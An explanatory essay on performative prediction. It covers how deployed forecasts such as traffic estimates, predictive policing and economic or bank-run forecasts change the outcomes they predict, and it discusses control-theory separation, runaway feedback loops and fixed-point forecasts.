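# Can AI systems observe the world without already changing it?

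## What would it mean to observe without changing anything?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as how long a drive will take, whether a borrower will repay, or which video a viewer is likely to watch. People use these estimates to make decisions, and those decisions can change the events being estimated. A prediction that influences its own outcome is called a performative prediction, and this influence is called performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an act rather than describing one. Economists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave machine learning its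 first general theory of them.

### Training a predictive model

Suppose an app shows drivers the fastest route home. Its developers start with records of past drives. Each record pairs some features (the hour, the weather, the road, the speed of the cars on it) with an outcome, the number of minutes the drive took. The model is a formula that estimates the minutes from the features, and it contains adjustable numbers called parameters. To choose them, the developers need a loss, which is a measure of how bad each error is. A common choice is squared error. If a drive took 26 minutes, an estimate of 20 has a loss of 36, and an estimate of 25 has a loss of 1. Training is the search for the parameters that make the average loss over the records as small as possible.

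The records are only a sample, though, and the developers care about future drives. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, connect the two by treating the population as a probability distribution. The data distribution is the frequency of each combination of features and outcomes in the population where the model is in use. If X is the features, Y the outcome and f the model, the developers would like to minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution, E[loss(f(X), Y)], which statisticians call the risk. They cannot compute it, so they minimise the average loss over their sample instead. That works well when the sample is large, the model is not too flexible for it, and every record is an independent draw from the same distribution that will produce the new cases. Developers also keep some records out of training and test the finished model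 on them. A good test score carries over to new drives provided that the distribution has not changed.

Deployment means putting a model to use, so that its outputs reach people or trigger decisions. Standard machine learning assumes that deployment does not change the data distribution. For many tasks this is reasonable. Hardt and Recht introduce prediction with the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the rings on its shell. The rule is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. The guess is not very reliable, but it has no effect on the snail. The assumption is also convenient, because a fixed distribution gives "the best model" a definite meaning. But because the assumption is built into the formulas, they cannot represent an effect of the model on its data. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in their tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction*,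 call the result a "static description of the world".

The traffic app can break the assumption in one evening. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a case in which a concert has just ended, an accident partly blocks the main road, and a small country road looks faster. Suppose the app shows 30 minutes for the main road and 18 for the country road. The 18-minute estimate is fair for the country road as recorded, with few cars on it. Then thousands of concertgoers see the estimate, take that road and jam it. Delay makes the problem worse because displayed travel times reflect the traffic of a moment ago and leave out the choices that other drivers are making now, as *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) points out. The result is a distribution shift, a change in the data distribution between training and use, caused here by deploying the model.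 Real services can have similar effects. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) fed recommendations from four navigation services into simulated cities and found that traffic concentrated on fewer roads as more drivers followed the recommendations.

### Four points of contact

Such a system can touch the world at four points:

1. Collecting the data. The app takes speeds from drivers' phones, and people who know that a company is logging their speed may drive differently.
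2. Announcing an output. An estimate appears on a screen and changes what drivers believe about the roads.
3. Having someone act on it. Drivers leave the main road.
4. Retraining on what follows. The developers fit a new model to data that include tonight's jam, then deploy it, so that tonight's estimates help to shape tomorrow's.

A system that "only predicts" can still change the world, because that description rules out only actions by the system itself. A traffic app doesn't steer any cars, but drivers act on its predictions and fill up the country road.

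The contact can be slight at any of the four points, but not because the system only predicts. A camera on a bridge collects data without slowing a car. An announcement that no driver heeds leaves the traffic as it was, which is why Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, measure the share of sampled drivers who changed their route because of a prediction. Retraining moves no cars itself, but it is on the list because it carries the effects of one model into the next. This closes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data that shape its later outputs. Developers can cut the loop by never updating the model. Some events, such as the jam after the concert, will happen whatever the system predicts.

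### Seeing a value and setting it

The developers' records contain plenty of jams, but they show what happened while drivers were choosing roads for their own reasons. The app gives drivers a new reason, so even a good model of those records might not predict this jam.

Statisticians distinguish between seeing a value and setting it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) uses a garden sprinkler as an example. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season by doing so.

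Hardt and Recht put numbers to the distinction with an invented population. Half the people exercise, and those who do are never overweight and never develop heart disease. Among the rest, one in three is overweight and one in three, independently, develops heart disease. The rate of heart disease in the whole population is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among overweight people it is 1/3, because being overweight shows that a person does not exercise. Now imagine making everybody overweight while leaving their exercise habits alone. The rate stays at 1/6, since weight never had any influence on it. In symbols:

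- conditioning (seeing): P(heart disease | overweight) = 1/3
- intervening (setting): P(heart disease | do(overweight)) = 1/6

The two can be equal. Hardt and Recht describe another population, in which being overweight prompts people to exercise, and both calculations give 1/6. Which case applies depends on what causes what, and determining that requires assumptions that cannot be verified from the data alone.

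A short travel time on the country road is good evidence that the road is quiet, but it won't stay quiet if a thousand cars are sent there because of it. Deploying a model is also an intervention. Perdomo and colleagues treat the distribution that follows a deployment as the outcome of intervening on the model's parameters. The training records, however, come from a time when a different model, or no model, was in use.

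### Private and public predictions

A prediction can affect its target only if it reaches somebody. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions from public ones. A prediction is public if it reaches someone who could react to it, and private otherwise. A travel estimate that the app's engineers compute but never release is private, while the same estimate on a driver's phone is public. A credit score that the applicant never sees is also public if a loan officer uses it to set the interest rate. Some cases fall in between. Rodemann and colleagues imagine a company that tests its route predictions on selected users in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. Other drivers don't see the predictions, but they share the roads with the users who do.

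Publishing a prediction does not by itself make it performative. Announcing an eclipse, for example, does not change the moon's orbit. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) makes the same point about Halley's comet and contrasts it with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent, and their withdrawals ruin it. This forecast was false when it began to circulate but soon became true, so it is called self-fulfilling. The forecast for the country road is self-negating, because predicting that the road will be fast makes it slow.

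An eclipse forecast leads people to travel and fill the roads, but it doesn't affect the eclipse. Performativity concerns a prediction's effect on its own target. The same forecast can leave the astronomer's data unchanged and make the traffic app's estimates wrong for a day.

The difference between the eclipse and the bank also affects how one judges a forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. If the app gives a 70 per cent chance that the country road will take under 20 minutes, it should take under 20 minutes on 70 of every 100 such evenings. That definition is enough for the astronomer, but for a public forecast one must also specify whether those evenings came before or after drivers could see the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high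 interest rate, which pushes the risk above the estimate. The model may fit the old loans well and still be wrong about the loans it helps to price. A match between forecast and outcome also doesn't prove that the forecaster understood anything, since some announced forecasts come true because people reacted to them. A forecast that matches the outcome it produces is called a fixed point. Merton remarks that someone who predicted a bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along.

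### The claim under test

Separation between observing and acting is clean when the data distribution is the same whichever model the operators deploy. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data distribution that arises when that model is in use; the rule D is the distribution map. Clean separation then means that

D(θ) = D(θ′) for every pair of models θ and θ′.

Models that forecast eclipses satisfy this condition. The traffic app does not if favouring the country road leads to different travel times than favouring the main road. When the condition holds, the ordinary static setting of machine learning applies, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*.

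The condition allows the world to change for reasons unrelated to the model. Snow, school holidays and a new bridge all change travel times, whatever the app displays. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models the data at each step as a combination of the response to the deployed model and drift from outside, with a number between 0 and 1 setting their relative strength. Only the response to the model counts against clean separation. A fair comparison therefore tests models under the same outside conditions. Comparing Monday under the old version with Tuesday under the new one would not isolate the model's effect, because rain on Tuesday could also have changed travel times.

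Clean separation also does not mean that an app is harmless. It concerns only frequencies. If one version of the app sends one driver by the country road and an otherwise identical driver by the main road, and another version does the reverse, the distribution could be the same under both versions even though the choice between them affects both drivers. Clean separation also covers only the features and outcomes in the data, which do not include the noise in a village along the country road. Read strictly, it compares deployed models only with one another, not with having no app, so an app that drew the same extra traffic onto the roads whatever it recommended would pass.

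The condition matters for supervising AI systems because overseers usually have to approve a model using data from before its deployment. A good score on those data will hold after deployment only if deployment does not change the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that without clean separation, the available data in general provide no information about how a given model will perform in use.

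### Changing the world and changing the record

A system can also change what gets into the data without changing the world. Suppose the app learns travel times from its users' phones and has been sending all its users by the country road for a month. It now has almost no recent records from the main road, even though the main road itself may not have changed.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, find both kinds of effect in lending. A bank that uses a model to choose its borrowers sees repayments only from the applicants it approved, which alters the record. Charging some of them a higher rate may also cause them to default, which alters the world. On policing, Hardt and Recht observe that crime appears in the data only where there are police to find it, and Perdomo and colleagues add that predictions of crime affect where police go, which may deter crime. A model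 that directs patrols to a district could therefore raise the number of crimes recorded there while lowering the number committed.

Clean separation is a condition on the population, so a change in the record alone does not violate it. In practice the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart, because developers know the population only through their records, and a shift in the records can come from a change in the population or in what gets recorded. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Traffic counters on the main road would add the missing drives to the record, but they would not reduce traffic on the country road.

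## When can observing and acting be separated exactly?

The best case for separation comes from control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and thermostats. A controller reads measurements and chooses actions that keep some quantity, called the state, near a target. Because the measurements are noisy, the controller also has to estimate the state. In some problems, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller independently, and the combination is still the best possible. This result is called the separation principle.

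The principle holds for problems with three features. The state responds linearly, so doubling an action doubles its effect. The disturbances and measurement errors are Gaussian, which means they follow the bell curve. The penalty for missing the target is quadratic, so a state twice as far from the target is penalized four times as much. The best controller is then the one an engineer would build for a perfectly visible state, with the current estimate treated as the truth. Engineers call this policy certainty equivalence. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) describes it as the simplest and most widely used policy for partly observed systems, though it is generally not the best one outside this class.

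### An autopilot that steers without disturbing its own view

Let x be a ship's distance from its intended course. Every minute the autopilot shifts the ship by u, wind and current shift it by an unpredictable w, and a satellite gives a position y with an error v. Writing x' for the position a minute later,

x' = x + u + w, y = x + v,

where w and v are independent of each other and from minute to minute, and both have variance 1 (variance is the average squared deviation from the mean). Let S be the variance of the autopilot's error just after a satellite reading. During the next minute the wind adds 1 to it, which makes S + 1. Then a new reading arrives with an error variance of 1. The best weighted average of two independent estimates has a variance equal to the product of their variances divided by the sum, so

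S_new = (S + 1)/(S + 2).

Starting from S = 1, the variance falls to 0.667, then 0.625, then 0.619. It settles where S = (S + 1)/(S + 2), or S² + S − 1 = 0, which gives S = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

This calculation does not include the action u. The autopilot has the value of u, so it shifts its estimate by the same u that moves the ship, and steering does not change the gap between the two. Its uncertainty settles at 0.618 whether or not it steers, and however hard.

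Likewise, the best rule for choosing actions does not depend on the noise. If the aim is to minimise the average of x² + u² per minute, an autopilot that could measure x exactly would do best by setting u = −0.618x. One with noisy readings should use the same rule with its estimate in place of x. The number 0.618 appears in both the estimation and control halves of this example because their equations are mirror images. The general result needed a careful proof. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) calls it far from obvious and criticises early treatments for overlooking that a nonlinear steering rule can make the state non-Gaussian.

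The autopilot still changes the world when the principle holds. Without steering, the variance of the ship's position grows by 1 every minute, without limit. Under the best rule, it settles at about 1.79. Two autopilots with different rules therefore produce different data distributions, so clean separation in the earlier sense, D(θ) = D(θ′), fails. Only the uncertainty about the position is unaffected, and only if the distance each action moves the ship is known exactly. The traffic app doesn't meet this condition, because the number of drivers who will follow its advice isn't known in advance.

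### Actions that change what can be learned

Suppose now that the autopilot does not know how strongly the ship responds to the helm:

x' = x + bu, with b unknown.

If it can see the position exactly, a single nonzero action reveals b, which is (x' − x)/u. But u = 0 teaches it nothing, since the ship stays where it is whatever b may be. Noise makes the effect gradual. Wang and colleagues study observations of the form y = θu + e, where θ is the unknown response and e is noise with variance 1. If the variance of the controller's belief about θ is P before the action, afterwards it is

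P/(1 + Pu²).

If the variance P starts at 1, the action u = 0 leaves it unchanged, u = 1 halves it, and u = 3 reduces it to 0.1. An action has a dual effect if it changes both the state and what the controller can learn. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this double role in 1960 and called the subject dual control.

Certainty equivalence can now go badly wrong. If the autopilot's best estimate of b is zero, steering appears to take effort and have no effect, so the autopilot sets u = 0. It then learns nothing, so the estimate stays at zero and it never steers, even if the helm works. A better controller would accept somewhat worse performance now in order to learn, for instance by randomising a few of its actions. Deciding how much to probe is hard, and Wang and colleagues note that even their one-parameter model generally has no closed-form solution.

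Uncertainty about b is only one source of a dual effect. If satellite readings became less accurate the farther the ship strayed from its course, steering would change the quality of the measurements even if b were known. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) analyses this kind of dual effect, which arises from the measurement noise. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) shows with an example that a communication link between sensor and controller can also create a dual effect.

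In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions have no dual effect, meaning that they do not affect the variance of the estimation error. The "if" part holds. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in the argument for the "only if" part and gave a counterexample, in which acting on the estimate is best although actions do affect the error. Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen in a single decision, when the action changes what the controller will know but not the expected cost of everything that follows. That is the case if later costs depend on the true θ and not on how well the controller knows it. A dual effect therefore matters for the choice of action only when knowing more would reduce later costs.

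### Witsenhausen's two controllers

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that keeps the linear response, the Gaussian noise and the quadratic cost, but divides the work between two controllers who cannot communicate. In Lu and Li's description (*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, 2026), the first controller observes the starting state exactly and may shift it, which adds k² times the square of the shift to the cost. The second observes the shifted state through noise of variance 1 and tries to cancel that state. The cost also includes the square of whatever remains, but not the second controller's action.

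In the classic example, the starting state has a standard deviation of 5 and k is 0.2. If the first controller does nothing and the second makes the best use of its noisy reading, the average cost is 0.962. Letting both controllers use linear rules, in which each action is proportional to the controller's observation, lowers this only to 0.960. If the first controller instead moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5, the shifts cost 0.40 on average. The remaining cost is almost zero, because noise of this size rarely makes +5 look like −5.

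A single controller remembers its own measurements and actions, so it can subtract the effect of an action from what it sees next. Witsenhausen's second controller has no record of what the first measured or did, and the first controller's action affects what information reaches it. How accurately the second can estimate the state therefore depends on the first's rule, and choosing that rule well requires considering how the second will interpret the result. This is why the separation principle fails even though every formula in the problem is familiar. A team that trains a model on data shaped by another company's system is in a similar position if it does not know what that system did.

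Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, had already confirmed numerically that linear rules are best for some parameters and nonlinear rules for others. Lu and Li proved where the boundary lies. If the standard deviation of the starting state is at most 1/2, linear rules are best for every k. Above that, nonlinear rules are better whenever k is below a threshold that rises towards 2 as the standard deviation increases. In the classic example, the standard deviation is 5 and k is far below the threshold of about 1.98, so nonlinear rules are better.

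### When patrols decide what enters the record

In all of these problems, the controller receives a measurement whatever it does. Predictive policing software does not always receive one. It forecasts crime from past records, police send patrols to the places it flags, and only what the patrols find there becomes new records. Similarly, a recommender system's log contains reactions only to items the system displayed.

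Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this could mean for Oakland, California. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on police records of drug crime for every day of 2011. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. They estimated where drug crime really was by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent patrols mostly to places that the records already over-represented. Police would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times that rate, although estimated drug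 use was about equal across these groups.

So far the bias comes only from the records. To study a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in targeted squares by 20 per cent, and they fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecasts. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted squares then grew well beyond its level in the original run. The direction of this result follows almost directly from the assumption, but the simulation still shows that the algorithm cannot detect that the extra records came from extra patrols.

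The Markup (2021) points out that no police department acted on these forecasts. PredPol told the news site Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure it independently. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) also cites reported emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the company predicted. Other critics doubted the map of drug use, since people do not always use drugs where they live. That objection weakens the comparison with true crime but does not affect the 20 per cent simulation, which does not use the map.

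### Why more records do not correct the error

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with an urn model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the officer visits, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The model is favourable to the police, because the officer finds crime at each area's true rate.

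If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. With a crime rate of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get about 52 per cent of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. B's slightly higher crime rate leads to more visits, which produce more records, while crimes in A go unrecorded whenever the officer is away.

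The urn model is the reverse of the autopilot case, where actions moved the ship but did not affect the accuracy of the estimate. The patrols in the urn model have no effect on crime, yet the estimate of crime becomes completely wrong.

Ensign and colleagues then used the Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents first to the runner-up and then to a randomly chosen area. The busiest area started with 609 balls in the urn, the runner-up with 379 and the random area with 7. Based on estimated drug use, the busiest area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0 per cent in the second. In both, its share went to 100 per cent. Crimes reported by residents reduce this error, because they enter the record wherever the officer is. But even when reports had the same weight as crimes the officer found, the model's equations give shares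 of about 60 and 66 per cent, which are still too high.

They correct for this by discarding finds in proportion to patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols find there and 10 per cent of those they find in B. The chance of visiting an area multiplied by the chance of keeping a find there is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. In the urn model, this recovered the true shares. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the forecasts fluctuated widely around the right values.

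With a 99 to 1 split of patrols and equal crime rates, the method keeps fewer than 2 in 100 finds. It also requires patrols to find crime, and residents to report it, at rates that track the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise, and later research gives reason to worry. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá and trained models on victims' reports alone. The models still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less. Leaving out the patrols' own finds removes the feedback loop, but the data still depend on which crimes victims report.

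There is less evidence from actual policing. PredPol's founders ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which either the algorithm or human analysts chose each day's patrol areas. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, which suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts. But Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate after long use. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Oakland's council voted to ban predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

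Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, an older method that maps the density of past crimes. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in average police share in five. However, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under one version of the older method and three under the other. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. The loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, so the Oakland result does not predict which neighbourhoods will suffer elsewhere. Semsar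 and colleagues note that patrols in their simulation never deter crime, a limitation shared by the Oakland and urn simulations.

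## Can a public forecast be right about people who react to it?

The crime rates in the patrol simulations could not respond to predictions, but an economic forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people can read it and change their plans. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes correct economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that many economists of the time hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern thought better statistics would not help, because the problem comes from publishing the forecast.

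### Morgenstern's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. If an economic forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it.
2. Their actions change the outcome that the forecast was about.
3. A forecast that leaves out this reaction is therefore wrong.
4. A forecaster who corrects for the reaction must publish the corrected forecast, and people react to that one too. The same goes for every later correction.

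Morgenstern concluded that no published forecast can be right. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) retells a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

Morgenstern illustrated the fourth step with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at the earlier station, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on without end.

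The first two steps are often true, but people reacting to every forecast doesn't make every forecast wrong, since a reaction might also bring the outcome to the announced value. Merton described forecasts that were false at first but came true because people acted on them. His main example was American labour unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so many accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unions right. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Either expectation, that Black workers would break strikes or that they wouldn't, could come true if the unions acted on it.

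Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper gave the name "Oedipus effect" to any influence of a prediction on the predicted event. The name comes from the legend in which a prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Popper's term as a new name for Merton's idea, but Popper's definition also covers forecasts that defeat themselves.

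### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately the political scientist Herbert Simon, asked whether a forecaster could find a value that would still be correct after people reacted to it. Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecaster announces p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, so the forecaster needs a fixed point of the response function R.

Suppose wheat growers plant more when they expect a higher price, and that if they expect p dollars a tonne, the price turns out to be

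R(p) = 500 − 1.5p.

Without a forecast, growers expect last year's price of 220, so the price will be 170. An economist who publishes 170 will be wrong, because growers will plant less and the price will be 245. Publishing 245 instead would lead to a price of 132.50. Each correction misses by more than the one before, as Morgenstern feared. But a forecast of 200 is right, since 500 − 1.5 × 200 = 200. An economist who knows R can solve the equation and publish 200 at once.

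Buck had assumed that the 1954 result requires the successive corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. The wheat example shows why, since the correct forecast exists even though the corrections move ever farther from 200.

Simon applied the idea to elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Let p be the forecast vote share, from 0 to 1, and let g(p) = R(p) − p be the amount by which the outcome, R(p), exceeds the forecast.

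- If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, so g(0) ≥ 0.
- If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0.
- If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then g is continuous too.

By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere. At that point R(p) = p, and the forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once. Economists later built this self-consistency into the theory of rational expectations.

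The proof's only assumption about voters is that their response to the forecast is continuous. It covers bandwagon effects, underdog effects and any mixture of the two, so Morgenstern's argument fails as a general proof that accurate public forecasts are impossible.

### When the response jumps

Continuity is a real restriction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points to school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff. Suppose that the prediction is a student's chance of graduating, that the cutoff is 0.7, and that a certain kind of student graduates with probability 0.8 with help and 0.6 without it. Then

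- R(p) = 0.8 if p is below 0.7
- R(p) = 0.6 if p is 0.7 or more.

Any forecast below 0.7 triggers help for the student and turns out too low, while a forecast of 0.7 or higher triggers no help and turns out too high. On a graph, R jumps across the line where outcome equals forecast without touching it. So no single number is correct, even for a forecaster who knows everything about the student and the school.

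In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John D. Barrow objected to Simon's proof on similar grounds, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. He is right about a single voter, but in an electorate of a million, the vote share moves in steps of a millionth. If voters differ in how large a lead would change their minds, the share responds almost smoothly, and some forecast will be right to within a rounding error. The objection applies again when many people respond to the same number, as the counsellors do.

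Harel accepts the theorem's logic but argues that its assumptions often fail, either because the response jumps or because no definite response function exists. Harel also cites the sociologist Richard Henshel, who suspected that the theorem might not be true of any real case. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of trade under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Even given the 1954 result, whether a correct forecast exists is therefore an empirical question that depends on how the people in question respond.

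### A bank with three correct forecasts

Even a perfectly smooth response can leave the forecaster in difficulty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system announces the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

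f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when f(p) = p. This requires one of the three brackets to be zero, so p must be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

Now suppose that the newspaper covers many similar banks, one group after another, and always announces the share of runs in the previous group. If the groups are large, each new forecast is f applied to the last one. Two newspapers that start on either side of 0.6 drift apart:

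| Forecast | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 update | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| After 5 updates | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| After 10 updates | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| After 15 updates | 0.104 | 0.887 |

The slope of f explains the pattern, because each update near a fixed point multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so nearby forecasts move closer to those values. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so any small error grows by more than a fifth with each update. A newspaper that updates this way will never settle on 0.6 unless it starts exactly there.

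Limiting the slope of f would rule out such cases. If any change in p changes f(p) by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change, Banach's fixed point theorem guarantees exactly one correct forecast, and repeated updating converges to it from any starting forecast. The bank-run function breaks this condition around 0.6, where depositors overreact to small changes in the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard for an honest forecast, because a reader can rely on an announced probability only if it is close to the real one. By that standard, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally good, but depositors fare very differently under them. One in ten such banks suffers a run in the first case, and nine in ten in the second. The newspaper cannot choose between the two on accuracy alone, so when an AI system makes the forecast, someone has to decide who should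 choose.

Finding the fixed points also requires knowing the response function. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this is demanding because the response depends on how much people believe the forecast. In the wheat example, suppose growers expect a price halfway between the forecast and last year's 220. The correct forecast is then about 191, and an economist who publishes 200 will see a price of 185. A forecaster who misjudges her credibility can therefore miss a fixed point even when one exists.

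Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging for some situations. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. People in the model revise their expectations after each mistake. If a significant proportion of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast is possible, because the announcement gives people something to coordinate on. The forecaster's main difficulty in that case is getting people to believe the forecast.

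### Learning the forecast from people's reactions

Perdomo provides an efficient way to find a correct forecast, which the 1954 papers did not. The method works even when the response function is unknown and discontinuous. However, its forecasts can be partly random and need only be right on average across many checks.

Let x be a person's features, p the forecast and y the outcome. Each check is a function c(x, p) that gives some cases more weight than others, for instance students with poor attendance. The forecaster passes if, for every check in a chosen collection,

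|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance and the average covers outcomes that occur after people have seen the forecasts. If the only check gives every case equal weight, the condition is that the average forecast matches the average outcome. Richer collections demand a match within many groups and at different forecast levels, which computer scientists call multicalibration.

One way to meet the condition is K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. Before each forecast, the program adds up its past misses, y − p, for every candidate forecast, giving more weight to past cases with similar features and similar forecasts. Call this sum S(p). A positive S(p) means forecasts near p have been too low for people like this one. The program announces 1 if S(1) is zero or positive. Otherwise, it announces 0 if S(0) is zero or negative. In the remaining cases,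 S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the program searches for a value in between where S(p) = 0.

Such a value exists by the intermediate value theorem, which also proved the 1954 result. Here the theorem is applied to S, which is continuous because the designers chose a smooth measure of similarity, so people's reactions can change abruptly as the forecast changes. Whatever outcome follows, the new error cannot reinforce the accumulated old ones, so the average error after n forecasts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. To make a forecaster for later use, Perdomo keeps all n forecasting rules the program produced and picks one at random for each new person. The error falls at the same rate as in ordinary prediction, where nobody reacts.

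In the school example, the forecasts would have to cluster around the cutoff. Suppose the program gives half the students 0.699 and the other half 0.701. The first group gets help and graduates at a rate of 0.8, while the second gets none and graduates at 0.6. The average is 0.7, which matches the average forecast. But no student gets a correct forecast, and chance effectively decides which students with identical records get help. The checks miss this because they are continuous in p, so 0.699 and 0.701 produce nearly the same result.

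The guarantee also requires that a person's outcome depend only on her features and her own forecast, not on anyone else's forecast. A counsellor with time for only ten students would break this condition, because giving one student a place takes it away from another. The program also has to learn how people react by issuing forecasts to them and recording what happens, since it can't observe those reactions before it has announced anything. Its early mistakes therefore affect real people.

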